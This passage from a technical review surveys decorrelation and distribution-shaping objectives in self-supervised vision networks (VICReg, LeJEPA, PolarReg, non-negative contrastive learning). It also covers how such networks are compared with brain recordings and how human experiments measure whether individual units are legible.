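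The proof doesn't cover real projectors, whose weights are learned. Mialon and colleagues conjecture that these weights stay close enough to their random starting point for the result to hold. Their measurements on small sets of encoder units give this only modest support. A statistical test classed 38% of pairs as independent in Barlow Twins and 34% in VICReg, but also 33% in a network trained with labels, with uncertainties of 2 to 3 percentage points. The network trained with labels had the weakest average dependence of all.

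Random projectors did much better on a problem with a known answer. Mialon and colleagues mixed several signals linearly and trained a linear encoder to separate them, applying only variance and covariance penalties to the output of a random projector. The recovered signals had a correlation of 0.999 with the originals, compared with 0.81 for whitening, so the penalty had found the rotation that whitening does not determine. The method failed with a learned projector. It also did poorly when each mixed signal was distorted nonlinearly, with a correlation of 0.85. A decorrelation penalty can therefore single out particular axes in the layer that feeds the projector, but the evidence comes from random projectors and linear mixtures.

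### Decorrelating units and spreading inputs apart

*Contrastive* methods, such as SimCLR, prevent collapse by pushing the outputs for different photographs apart. *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* (Garrido, Chen and colleagues, 2022) showed that this is closely related to decorrelation, although contrastive methods compare two photographs across all the units and decorrelation compares two units across all the photographs.

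Arrange the activities in a matrix $K$ with one row per unit and one column per photograph. Let $L_{\text{units}}$ be the sum of the squared dot products between different rows, and $L_{\text{photos}}$ the same sum for different columns. If each unit has an average of zero, $L_{\text{units}}$ is a decorrelation penalty, apart from a constant factor. For any matrix,

$$L_{\text{units}}+\sum_{\text{rows}}\lVert\text{row}\rVert^4 \;=\; L_{\text{photos}}+\sum_{\text{columns}}\lVert\text{column}\rVert^4 .$$

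A matrix of two units and three photographs is small enough to check:

| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The dot product of the rows is 1, and counting the pair in both orders gives $L_{\text{units}}=2$. Each row has a squared length of 2, and squaring these values adds 4 + 4, for a total of 10. The dot products between the columns are −1, −1 and 0. Squaring them and counting each pair in both orders gives $L_{\text{photos}}=4$. The columns have squared lengths of 2, 1 and 1, and squaring these values adds 4 + 1 + 1, so the total is again 10.

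If all the rows have one fixed length and all the columns have another, the extra sums are constant, so minimising one penalty also minimises the other. Most methods fix only the row lengths or only the column lengths, so the equivalence is approximate, but Garrido and colleagues prove limits on how far the penalties can differ. They also raised SimCLR's accuracy to VICReg's through careful tuning. A contrastive network is therefore a poor control for the effects of decorrelation, since its training applies much the same pressure.

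### LeJEPA's Gaussian target

VICReg constrains only the variances and covariances of a network's outputs, while *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) constrains their whole distribution. The name refers to joint-embedding predictive architectures, networks that predict the output for one view of an input from the output for another. Balestriero and LeCun argue that the outputs should follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which has the same bell curve in every direction.

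Balestriero and LeCun start from the fact that nobody knows in advance what the network's output will be used for. Suppose someone later fits a linear model to two uncorrelated units. The uncertainty of each fitted coefficient is inversely proportional to that unit's variance. If both variances are 1, the total uncertainty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. If they are 1.8 and 0.2, which have the same sum, it is proportional to 0.56 + 5 = 5.56. Equal variances are therefore the safest choice. For predictions based on an input's nearest neighbours, they also derive the Gaussian shape of the output distribution.

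The regulariser SIGReg projects a batch of outputs onto many random directions and measures how far each projection departs from a standard bell curve. Cramér and Wold proved that two distributions with the same projection in every direction are identical. The largest network in the SIGReg paper's main ImageNet comparison reached 79% accuracy.

The units of a perfectly isotropic Gaussian are independent, which is a much stronger condition than being uncorrelated. But the distribution has no preferred axes, which is also why ICA can't separate Gaussian sources. Units that blend cats with cars therefore satisfy the target as well as units that represent each separately. The Gaussian's variance is also equal in every direction, unlike the uneven spectrum of mouse V1.

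Several papers from 2026 dispute the target of a round distribution, with equal variance in every direction. Jenkinson Alvarez (2026), in *Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs*, points out that later tasks usually have structure that makes some directions matter more than others. If the structure is known, the best covariance depends on it, and one can calculate how much worse equal variances are. If it is unknown, every fixed covariance is badly wrong for some structure, by a factor of up to the number of units. These results concern the worst-case variance of a linear task, not accuracy. Tandon, Borgi and colleagues (2026), in *LocaLeJEPA*, divide each batch into clusters and impose a round shape only within each cluster, so the clusters themselves can sit anywhere. They report higher accuracy than LeJEPA on several architectures.

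### A weak test and a conflicting goal

*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) reports two problems with LeJEPA. One is that SIGReg can miss a partial collapse. Das and Chaudhari generated batches of 256 outputs from 64 units, confined each batch to a 48-dimensional subspace, and adjusted the points within it to minimise SIGReg. The statistical test behind SIGReg accepted every batch as an isotropic Gaussian. When they confined the outputs to 32 dimensions, half the total, it still accepted 90% of the batches.

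This happens because a random direction almost never lines up with the empty part of the space. It overlaps the occupied part by nearly the same amount each time, so the projections all look about right. For a Gaussian cloud that fills $r$ of $d$ dimensions evenly, with an average variance of 1, the variance along a random direction itself varies by

$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)},$$

which is 0.010 for 48 of 64 dimensions. A variance estimated from a batch of $N$ outputs has a sampling error of about $2/N$ on the same scale, or 0.008 for a batch of 256. The sign of collapse is thus about as large as the noise. Adding more directions doesn't help, because they all use the same batch. With a batch of 1,024, the noise falls to 0.002, and the test rejects the 48-dimensional batches.

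The other problem is that the target conflicts with the term that matches views. In an isotropic Gaussian, the length of an output says nothing about its direction. But Das and Chaudhari show that if all the views of photograph $i$ have length $\rho_i$, the matching term is proportional to

$$\sum_i \rho_i^2 D_i ,$$

where $D_i$ measures how much the views disagree in direction. Consider a clear photograph with $D=0.1$ and an ambiguous one with $D=0.4$, and two available lengths, 1 and 2. Giving the ambiguous photograph the longer output costs 0.1 + 1.6 = 1.7, while giving it the shorter one costs 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The swap leaves the overall distribution of lengths unchanged, so the matching term favours short outputs for ambiguous photographs. Ambiguous photographs tend to lie between categories, which ties length to direction. Das and Chaudhari found this pattern in trained LeJEPA networks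 too, so training had not reached its stated target.

Their replacement, *PolarReg*, keeps two properties of the isotropic Gaussian and drops the third. The lengths must follow the distribution that a Gaussian would give them, concentrated near $\sqrt d$, and the angles between photographs must be distributed as if the directions were uniform. Length and direction may depend on each other. The angles reveal partial collapse much better than random projections do, because directions confined to fewer dimensions have larger dot products with one another. A comparison on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 categories, separates the effects:

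| Regulariser | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.9% |
| Lengths, angles and independence between them | 80.0% |
| Lengths and angles only | 81.0% |
| PolarReg, which also adjusts its own strength | 82.4% |

Enforcing the Gaussian target more strictly than SIGReg does gave better results, and dropping the independence requirement improved them further. On the full ImageNet, a large network trained with PolarReg took 86 passes through the data to match the accuracy that VISReg, a variant of LeJEPA, reached in 400. After 400 passes, PolarReg reached 78.8%, compared with 77.0% for VISReg. Some older methods remain competitive. In the same comparison, iBOT reached 79.8% with a smaller network.

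PolarReg doesn't favour legible units any more than LeJEPA does, because rotating the outputs changes neither their lengths nor the angles between them. But people can interpret one quantity it produces, the length of the output. Among photographs of ferrets, those with long outputs look clearer and less obstructed than those with short ones. A linear classifier was right on 76.7% of all test photographs and 91.8% of the tenth with the longest outputs.

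### Sparse targets with preferred axes

In *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) try to make individual units interpretable. They prove that rotating the outputs doesn't change any loss that depends only on the dot products or distances between them, as most contrastive losses do. To address this, they put a ReLU at the end of the projector so that no output can be negative.

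To make two photographs dissimilar, the loss pushes the dot product of their outputs toward zero. If negative values are allowed, the outputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) achieve this even though both photographs use both units. Without negative values, the terms of the dot product cannot cancel, so it is zero only when the photographs share no active units. Each photograph therefore activates only a few units, and photographs that share a unit tend to be similar.

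Wang and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the best code is unique apart from the order and scale of its units. They assume that photographs belong to hidden classes, that the two views behave like independent draws from one class, and that every class has at least one unambiguous member. Each unit then represents one class. If no photograph belongs to two classes, this is the code described in the opening section, with one unit per category, which is legible but not humanlike. Trained networks are less sparse, with about 10% of units active on a given photograph.

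Wang and colleagues tested legibility with stand-ins for human judgement and did not ask people to predict or describe what a unit responds to. For each unit, they measured what share of the photographs that activate it belong to its most common category. This share was higher than for ordinary contrastive learning. The photographs that activated each unit most also mostly showed one kind of object, rather than a mixture such as deer and aeroplanes. Finally, they estimated how much information each unit carries that the other units lack. This score rose from 0.79 to 5.93 for the ten best units, but the average over all units barely changed, from 0.47 to 0.48, so the improvement may be confined to a minority of units.

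Deleting units gives further evidence that the axes matter. When Wang and colleagues kept a random quarter of the 2,048 projector outputs, accuracy fell from 66.8% to 66.2% for ordinary contrastive learning and from 68.9% to 64.3% for the non-negative version. When they instead kept the quarter with the highest average activity, the non-negative version lost no accuracy. Its units therefore have more distinct roles than ordinary units, which are nearly interchangeable. Accuracy on the encoder's output was also slightly higher for the non-negative version, at 69.4% compared with 68.7%. But the non-negativity applies to the projector, which engineers normally discard, so anyone who wants the more legible units has to keep it.

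Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026), in *Rectified LpJEPA*, bring sparsity into the LeJEPA approach by changing the target distribution. In the simplest version, each unit's target is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, with every negative value replaced by zero. The expected number of active units out of $d$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert_0 = d\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

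where $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $u$. A mean of zero leaves half the units active, a mean one standard deviation below zero leaves 16%, and a mean 1.64 below leaves 5%. In tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, accuracy declined slowly as sparsity increased and dropped sharply only when more than about 95% of the entries were zero.

The results on ImageNet-100 depend on which layer the classifier reads:

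| Method | Active units | Accuracy from encoder | Accuracy from projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 100% | 84.2% | 78.9% |
| LeJEPA | 100% | 84.8% | 79.5% |
| Rectified LpJEPA, $\mu=0$ | 73% | 85.1% | 80.0% |
| Rectified LpJEPA, $\mu=-2.5$ | 2.2% | 82.0% | 67.8% |
| Non-negative contrastive learning | 0.9% | 82.6% | 76.9% |

Extreme sparsity lowers Rectified LpJEPA's score by about 3 points at the encoder but 12 at the projector, where the sparse units are. Non-negative contrastive learning is sparser still and loses much less at the projector, so having few active units doesn't necessarily cause a steep drop. The Rectified LpJEPA networks were also denser than the formula predicts, with 73% of units active where it predicts 50%, and 2.2% where it predicts 0.6%, although Kuang and colleagues found a close match in other experiments.

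Unlike an isotropic Gaussian, the rectified target changes shape when rotated, so it singles out particular axes, but it doesn't ensure that they correspond to concepts people have names for. The target treats units as independent, and networks trained on it showed less dependence between units than VICReg networks did. Beaks and feathers, for example, are correlated, so giving each its own unit would violate the target. Non-negative contrastive learning doesn't require independence, so its units can be as correlated as the things they represent.

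## Whether decorrelated networks match brains and human judgements better

In controlled comparisons, networks trained to decorrelate their units match brain activity about as well as contrastive networks and networks trained with labels. This is weaker evidence about individual units than it seems, because the most common measures give a layer the same score before and after a random rotation.

### Three ways to compare a network with a brain

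Researchers show the same images to people and to a network, then compare the two sets of responses. Most comparisons use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygenation in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Each voxel contains many neurons, so even a perfect match to a voxel is not a match to a single neuron.

An encoding model does this by regression. Let $X$ hold the network's activity, with one row per image and one column per unit, and let $Y$ hold the voxel responses. The regression looks for weights $W$ that bring $XW$ close to $Y$, and researchers score its predictions on new images. If a rotation $R$ turns the layer into $XR$, the regression can simply use the weights $R^{\top}W$ instead:

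$$(XR)(R^{\top}W)=XW .$$

A rotation leaves the predictions identical. This is also true with ridge regression, which many studies use, because its penalty depends on the sum of the squared weights, and a rotation doesn't change that sum.

Ordinary regression can also undo whitening, since multiplying by $C^{1/2}$ reverses multiplication by $C^{-1/2}$. So whitening a finished layer cannot change its score. If decorrelation during training improves the score, the network must have learned different features. With a ridge penalty, whitening can change the score, because a feature that barely varies needs large weights, which the penalty discourages.

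*Representational similarity analysis*, or RSA, compares a network with the brain without fitting a regression. For every pair of images, it measures how different the two responses are in the network and how different they are in the brain, then correlates the two lists. A rotation preserves distances, so it preserves the score, though the score can shift slightly in versions that measure difference by correlating the two patterns across units. Whitening changes distances, so it can change the score.

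The third approach pairs individual units. *Soft matching* assigns units in one system to units in the other to maximize their average correlation. If the cat unit and the car unit in the opening section's layer are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then after the 45-degree rotation each unit correlates at only 0.71 with its best match in the original layer. The matching score therefore falls from 1 to 0.71.

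| Measure | Effect of rotating the axes | Effect of whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | None | None |
| Ridge regression | None | Can change the score |
| RSA with distances | None | Can change the score |
| Soft matching | Can change the score | Can change the score |

Regression can also hide differences between networks and brains in other ways. Conwell et al. (2021), in *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models*, found that letting a regression reweight a network's features substantially improves its brain predictions. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, examined which parts of the brain's response the predictions recover. They used repeated recordings from eight people to find patterns across voxels in early and intermediate visual areas that reliably reappear when the same image is shown again. Three such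 patterns carried 89% of the weight in their analysis. In some cases, a trained network and a random one predicted the brain about equally well but recovered different patterns.

### Same architecture, different objective

Comparing published networks is a poor way to isolate the effect of a training objective. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) points out that earlier studies mostly used pretrained networks that differed in objective, architecture and training images at once.

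Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, compared five versions of AlexNet trained with a contrastive objective with AlexNets trained on category labels, keeping the architecture and images the same. The brain data came from the *ventral stream*, the pathway from early visual cortex towards the areas that support object recognition. One experiment used eight items at five orientations, and the other used 72 inanimate objects. Konkle and Alvarez fitted an encoding model to each voxel before comparing similarity matrices, so their measure also allows the features to be reweighted.

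| Share of explainable variance | Early visual areas | Posterior object areas | Anterior object areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation images, contrastive | 88% | 84% | 94% |
| Orientation images, labels | 82% | 91% | 87% |
| Inanimate objects, contrastive | 74% | 47% | 32% |
| Inanimate objects, labels | 65% | 41% | 28% |

In 56 of 60 statistical comparisons, the contrastive networks matched the brain better than the label-trained ones or showed no significant difference. After correction for the number of tests, the label-trained networks never did significantly better. The contrastive networks named objects much less accurately (37% against 59% on a nearest-neighbour test), so better categorization did not make a network more like the brain here. The choice of images mattered far more than the objective. With orientation images, both kinds of network explained nearly all the variance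 that could be explained given the noise in the recordings. With inanimate objects, they left around 70% of the explainable variance in the anterior areas unexplained.

Contrastive learning applies much the same pressure as decorrelation, so these results are indirect evidence about decorrelation. Similar comparisons on other networks gave similar results. *A Visual Encoding Model Based on Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* reports that a contrastive ResNet-50 predicted activity in several human visual areas as well as a label-trained one, or slightly better. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* found, in controlled comparisons among 224 models, that contrastive learning from images alone and training that links images to text predicted brain activity nearly equally well. Differences in training images had the largest and most consistent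 effect.

### Units for faces, scenes, bodies and words

The most direct brain test of a decorrelation penalty comes from Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. They trained AlexNet with the Barlow Twins loss, which uses no category labels, and showed it the images that neuroscientists use to locate brain regions selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words. In one late layer, 35.7% of units were selective for one of these four categories, compared with 14.6% in an untrained network. The untrained network's selectivity was weaker and did not carry over to a second set of images.

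The face-selective and scene-selective units also contributed to recognising different categories. When Prince and colleagues switched off all the face-selective units, a classifier using the network's representations lost 53 percentage points of accuracy on the ten worst-affected ImageNet categories, which included several breeds of dog. Switching off the scene-selective units barely reduced accuracy on those ten categories.

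To compare the units with the brain, Prince and colleagues predicted responses in face regions using only face-selective units, required every regression weight to be zero or positive, and added an L1 penalty to keep most weights at zero. The ban on negative weights makes the result depend on the network's axes. In the rotated cat-and-car layer, the first unit carries cats minus cars and the second carries cats plus cars. Predicting a voxel that responds only to cars would mean subtracting the first unit from the second, which requires a negative weight.

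Even with these restrictions, the correlation between predicted and measured responses averaged 0.58 for a face region, 0.69 for a scene region, 0.48 for a body region and 0.28 for a word region. A network trained only to tell faces apart reached 0.32 for the same face region. Under the restricted regression, the units that best predicted a region nearly always shared its preference. When Prince and colleagues used ordinary regression instead, every group of units predicted every region reasonably well, and this correspondence disappeared.

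This is good evidence that some of the network's axes line up with the brain's, but poor evidence that decorrelation caused the alignment, because the results also held for an AlexNet trained with Konkle and Alvarez's contrastive objective and for one trained on labels. The resemblance is also limited. *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex* ranked many categories by how selectively the cortex and various networks respond to them, and found only moderate agreement. A small set of mostly semantic properties explained the cortex's ranking, while the networks' rankings depended on a larger set of mostly visual ones.

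### A decorrelation loss for each layer

Networks trained on object recognition are surprisingly bad models of early visual cortex. On Brain-Score, a public leaderboard for brain prediction, models that recognise objects more accurately don't predict V1 or V2, the next area, any better. Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli (2023), in *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2*, suspected that a single loss at the end of a deep network constrains the early layers too little. They trained the first two layers of AlexNet separately, each with its own Barlow Twins loss. The first layer saw small patches with slight distortions, and the second saw patches twice as wide with stronger distortions.

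The resulting model predicted the responses of 103 macaque V2 neurons better than any other AlexNet tested, and better than any model of any architecture then on Brain-Score. V2 neurons respond more to natural textures than to noise with the same power spectrum, and the size of this difference varies between kinds of texture. The model's ranking of 15 textures by this difference correlated at 0.90 with the neurons' ranking, compared with 0.58 or less for a label-trained AlexNet and for one trained to resist adversarial changes, which are small alterations to an image designed to fool the network.

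The improvement depended on matching the difficulty of the task to the layer, not on decorrelation alone. An earlier layer-by-layer model used the same Barlow Twins loss with the usual strong distortions in every layer, and it predicted V2 worse than networks trained end to end.

Parthasarathy and colleagues also changed the loss and kept the rest of their method. SimCLR, a contrastive method, did almost as well as Barlow Twins, while SimSiam, which has neither a decorrelation nor a contrastive term, did much worse at V2. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that decorrelation, or its contrastive counterpart, makes a network more like the brain. But Bardes and colleagues found low correlations in ordinary SimSiam networks, so something other than redundant units could explain SimSiam's worse result. Checking this would require measuring the correlations in these particular layers.

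### Does a flatter spectrum help?

Whitening spreads activity over as many dimensions as possible. A common way to count them is the *effective dimensionality*,

$$D=\frac{\bigl(\sum_n\lambda_n\bigr)^2}{\sum_n\lambda_n^2},$$

where $\lambda_n$ is the variance along the $n$th principal component. For a white code with 10,000 dimensions, $D$ is 10,000. If the variances fall as $1/n$, roughly as in mouse V1, it is only about 58.

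Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner reported in 2024 that high-performing models of visual cortex benefit from high dimensionality. Whitening a finished layer raises $D$ to its maximum but gives an ordinary regression no new information, so this finding does not by itself support whitening. A useful increase in dimensionality has to come from additional features.

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, looked for dimensions that recur across networks with different architectures, tasks and training images. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its representational similarity to the human brain. This seems to conflict with the earlier result, but both can be true, since similarity matrices depend mostly on high-variance directions, while a regression can also draw on low-variance ones. Still, if ten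 dimensions are enough for a good score, the score is a poor measure of what decorrelation does to the other few hundred.

Evidence from V1 goes against whitening, which flattens the spectrum of variances. According to *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (2022), the variances in ordinary networks already fall off more slowly than in V1, and training networks to resist small changes in the image makes them fall slightly faster. The adversarially trained AlexNet in Parthasarathy and colleagues' comparison was also among the best at predicting the V2 neurons that behave most like V1 cells.

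### Human judgements

The V2 model made a deeper network's mistakes more like people's. Parthasarathy and colleagues froze the model's two layers, trained the rest of AlexNet on top with labels, and tested the network on distorted images. They measured *error consistency*, which is how often a network and a person are right or wrong on the same images, beyond what chance would produce given their overall accuracies. Their network scored 0.211, compared with 0.165 for an AlexNet trained entirely with labels and 0.176 for the adversarially trained networks. People scored 0.43 with one another, so the V2 layers closed about a sixth of the gap between the label-trained AlexNet and people.

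Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison involving similarity judgements in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*. For each of 162 networks, they measured the similarities it produces among 22,248 photographs of objects, split those similarities into 50 non-negative dimensions, and scored each dimension's universality by how consistently it reappears in other networks. Networks with more universal dimensions better predicted both human similarity judgements and neural responses in macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the ventral stream.

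Universal dimensions were also easier to interpret. Crowdworkers saw no visual or semantic theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with only 4% of the most universal. So more humanlike dimensions also seem to be more legible here, though this result is for dimensions extracted by an algorithm, not for the networks' own units.

The training objective had an effect when it changed the task substantially. Among networks with the same architecture and training images, those trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions. In a comparison of ten self-supervised ResNet-50s, the group containing Barlow Twins, SimCLR and three similar methods scored higher than a group trained on puzzles such as undoing an image's rotation, but the difference was not significant after correction ($p=0.065$). This comparison also could not isolate the effect of decorrelation,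 because Barlow Twins and SimCLR were in the same group.

Whitening after training can change agreement with human judgements more directly. Language models can turn a sentence into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two sentences is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between their lists. Suppose the lists have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another. Two sentences at (10, 1) and (10, −1), measured from the average, have a cosine of 0.98 even though they differ by two standard deviations in the second direction. Whitening moves them to (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the cosine drops to 0.

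In 2021, Jianlin Su and colleagues reported that whitening brings the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings closer to people's ratings of how similar the sentences are. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) later found that the benefit depends on the model and the task, and that whitening made embeddings worse for classification. This could be because some of the weak directions are mostly noise, which whitening amplifies along with the useful ones. Whitening also changes how similarity is measured only after training has finished, so it doesn't make the network learn more humanlike features.

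### How superposition hides agreement

Similarity measures that are unaffected by rotation can overstate how closely the individual units of two networks match, while superposition can make networks with the same features look different.

Two networks can represent the same three features and still match only partly under regression and RSA. For example, one network might have a unit for cats minus cars and a unit for dogs, while another has a unit for cats minus dogs and a unit for cars. If the three features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, regression from the first network to the second explains only two-thirds of the total variance, and RSA gives a score of 0.6.

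Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out the general case. If $z$ lists the features present in an input and the network's activity is $y=Az$, the similarity between inputs $i$ and $j$ is

$$y_i^{\top}y_j=z_i^{\top}A^{\top}A\,z_j .$$

The matrix $G=A^{\top}A$ describes how much the features overlap in the network. When many inputs have uncorrelated features of equal variance, the RSA score between networks $a$ and $b$ is approximately

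$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(G_aG_b)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}(G_a^2)\operatorname{Tr}(G_b^2)}} .$$

In the example, this is 3/5. If $A$ is a rotation, $G$ is the identity and the score stays at 1, which agrees with the earlier result. The score can fall below 1 when features have to share directions and the two networks arrange that sharing differently.

For two networks with $m$ units, $n$ features and independent random Gaussian weights, the expected score is about $m/(m+n+1)$. With 1,000 features, that gives 0.09 for 100 units and 0.33 for 500. The features can still be recoverable despite these low scores. If only ten are active at a time, compressed sensing theory puts the number of units needed to recover them on the order of $10\ln(1000/10)$, or 46. Compression explains only part of the drop in score, because the formula still gives only 0.50 with 1,000 units, when there is room for every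 feature. The rest comes from the random weights, which stretch some combinations of features and shrink others.

The distortion can reverse a ranking. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, some pairs of networks that shared only part of their features scored higher than pairs that shared all their features but were more compressed.

Mixing features lowers alignment scores more when units are matched one by one. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculate that a unit mixing $k$ features in equal parts has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with a unit that carries one of them, which is 0.58 for three features. They then trained pairs of small networks on the same 64 artificial features from different random starts. The two networks in each pair arranged the features differently, and almost no unit in one mixed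 them in nearly the same way as a unit in the other.

If superposition is the problem, a sparse autoencoder should help, and it often did. In the small networks, replacing units with autoencoder entries raised the matching score when there were 16 or 32 units but lowered it when there were eight. In pairs of ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, it raised the score in a deep layer but lowered it in an intermediate one. In vision transformers, it raised the score in both layers tested.

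Autoencoder entries also predicted the brain better than the original units did. In the one person whose results Longon and colleagues show in detail, prediction of ventral-stream voxels improved by 13.9% for ResNet-50 and 3.5% for a vision transformer. Results for the other three people were similar. They did not train an autoencoder on the brain data and did not need to, because the regression can mix separated features back together to fit each voxel. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder may be building new features instead of recovering existing ones. When they used autoencoders on both sides of a regression between networks, the scores mostly fell, probably because the two reconstruction errors add up.

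Liu and colleagues found a similar improvement in agreement between DINO and CLIP, two families of pretrained vision models. However, they trained the autoencoders jointly and required each model's entries to reconstruct the other model's activity, so some of the extra agreement may come from that training. Their theory also assumes that different networks pack features in unrelated ways, which may not be true of brains. Many animals have similar V1 cells and face cells, which suggests that some important features reliably get dedicated neurons.

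Superposition confounds comparisons between decorrelated networks and brains. If a decorrelation penalty leads a network to represent the same features with less overlap, its brain score could rise even though it has learned nothing that a network trained without the penalty hadn't.

### Comparing the axes themselves

One alternative is to find the preferred axes in each system and compare them. *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks* (Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla, 2025) does this with a method called *Sparse Component Alignment*. The method approximates the responses of a brain region or network layer as a product of two non-negative matrices, favouring sparse solutions. One matrix holds the responses of 20 components to each image, and the other holds the components' weights in each voxel or unit. Two images are linked if the same component responds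 most strongly to both. Marvi and colleagues repeat the factorisation 50 times, average the links, and correlate the brain's pattern of links with the network's. In simulations, rotating the axes lowered this correlation, while RSA scores barely changed.

The method resolves a puzzle about the visual system. Besides the ventral stream, visual cortex has a lateral stream involved in motion and social perception, and a dorsal stream that guides action. Networks trained to recognise objects ought to resemble the ventral stream most, but encoding models barely distinguish the three. The scores for AlexNet were:

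| Measure | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding model, untrained network | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.120 |
| Encoding model, trained network | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| RSA, trained network | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| Sparse Component Alignment, trained network | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

The network fits the dorsal stream best under the encoding model, but under Sparse Component Alignment it fits the ventral stream at least three times as well as either of the other streams, where its scores are close to those of an untrained network. Most of the components in the ventral stream were also easy to name. One component's response correlated at 0.80 with people's ratings of how prominent faces were in each image, and others tracked scenes, bodies, food and text.

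Not every measure that depends on axes shows the gap between streams. When Marvi and colleagues paired brain and network components one to one, the similarity was modest in all three streams. Direct matching to voxels also gives weak results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) searched six vision models for the autoencoder entry most similar to each voxel. The best single match had a cosine similarity of 0.76, but the average over voxels was about 0.24, even though the dictionaries searched had 16 times as many entries as the layers had units.

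Neither experiment tested an explicit decorrelation penalty. Marvi and colleagues compared networks trained with labels, contrastive losses and another self-supervised method, and saw no notable difference in what the components responded to. That fits the results for the Barlow Twins AlexNet. Its face and scene units matched the brain under a strict regression, but so did those of AlexNets trained without the penalty.

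## What makes a feature recognisable to people

Comparisons with the brain don't test legibility, so experimenters have also asked people to predict how features will respond to new images.

### Choosing between two images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used a forced choice to test how well people can predict a unit's activity from example images. Participants saw nine photographs that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it very little, then picked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The units came from InceptionV1, the network that contains 4e:55. Ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy was 82% with synthetic images designed to maximise the unit's activity, and near chance with no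 reference images. In a second experiment, people who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the same task on 767 units from nine networks and analysed 76,000 responses. Accuracy with photographs was around 80% for every network, and none was more legible than InceptionV1, one of the oldest. One reason to expect larger networks to do better was that they have more units, so they have less need for superposition. Another was that networks trained on more images tend to make more humanlike decisions, but networks whose decisions were closer to people's weren't more legible. This is some evidence against the premise that humanlike features are recognisable ones, although two networks can make similar decisions using different features.

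Zimmermann and colleagues made the task slightly harder by taking the new photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activity instead of the extremes of its range. Accuracy also dropped steeply here with reference photographs, and fell almost to chance with synthetic images. People could recognise what activates a unit most, but they could infer little from this about how it responds to other images.

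People can also choose correctly while misinterpreting the feature. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that the photographs activating a feather detector most strongly would mostly show birds, so a viewer couldn't tell whether it responds to feathers, beaks or leafy backgrounds. A viewer who thinks it detects beaks will still correctly choose the photograph of a bird.

### Solving the task by elimination

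Participants can also succeed without learning anything about what activates the unit. If the least activating photographs all show corn and one of the two new photographs does too, the other is probably the right answer, whatever the unit detects. Three participants in Borowski and colleagues' study said the least activating images played an important role in their decisions.

Colin and colleagues measured how much this strategy helps. They kept the least activating photographs but replaced the most activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's activation range, which reveal little about what it detects. If participants had relied only on the most activating images, accuracy should have fallen to 50%. Accuracy was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials).

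The two networks therefore have different baselines, so their raw scores can't be compared directly. In the 2023 experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting the baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32 (27 in Colin and colleagues' figures), which puts ViT-B/32 ahead.

The reversal depends on subtracting the baseline being the right correction. ResNet-50's baseline is 40 points below a perfect score and ViT-B/32's is about 46 points below. Each network covers roughly 57% of that distance, so by this measure they are tied. The task is flawed because it allows the elimination strategy, but the evidence that ViT-B/32 is the more legible network is weak.

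### Pointing and describing

In Colin and colleagues' own tasks, people click where a feature should fire ("where") or describe it ("what"), so they can't answer by eliminating a wrong option. The experiment compared six vision transformers, networks that divide an image into small square patches and process them together. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from category labels. The other four are *foundation models*, general-purpose networks that engineers adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text. All except ViT-S are about the same size.

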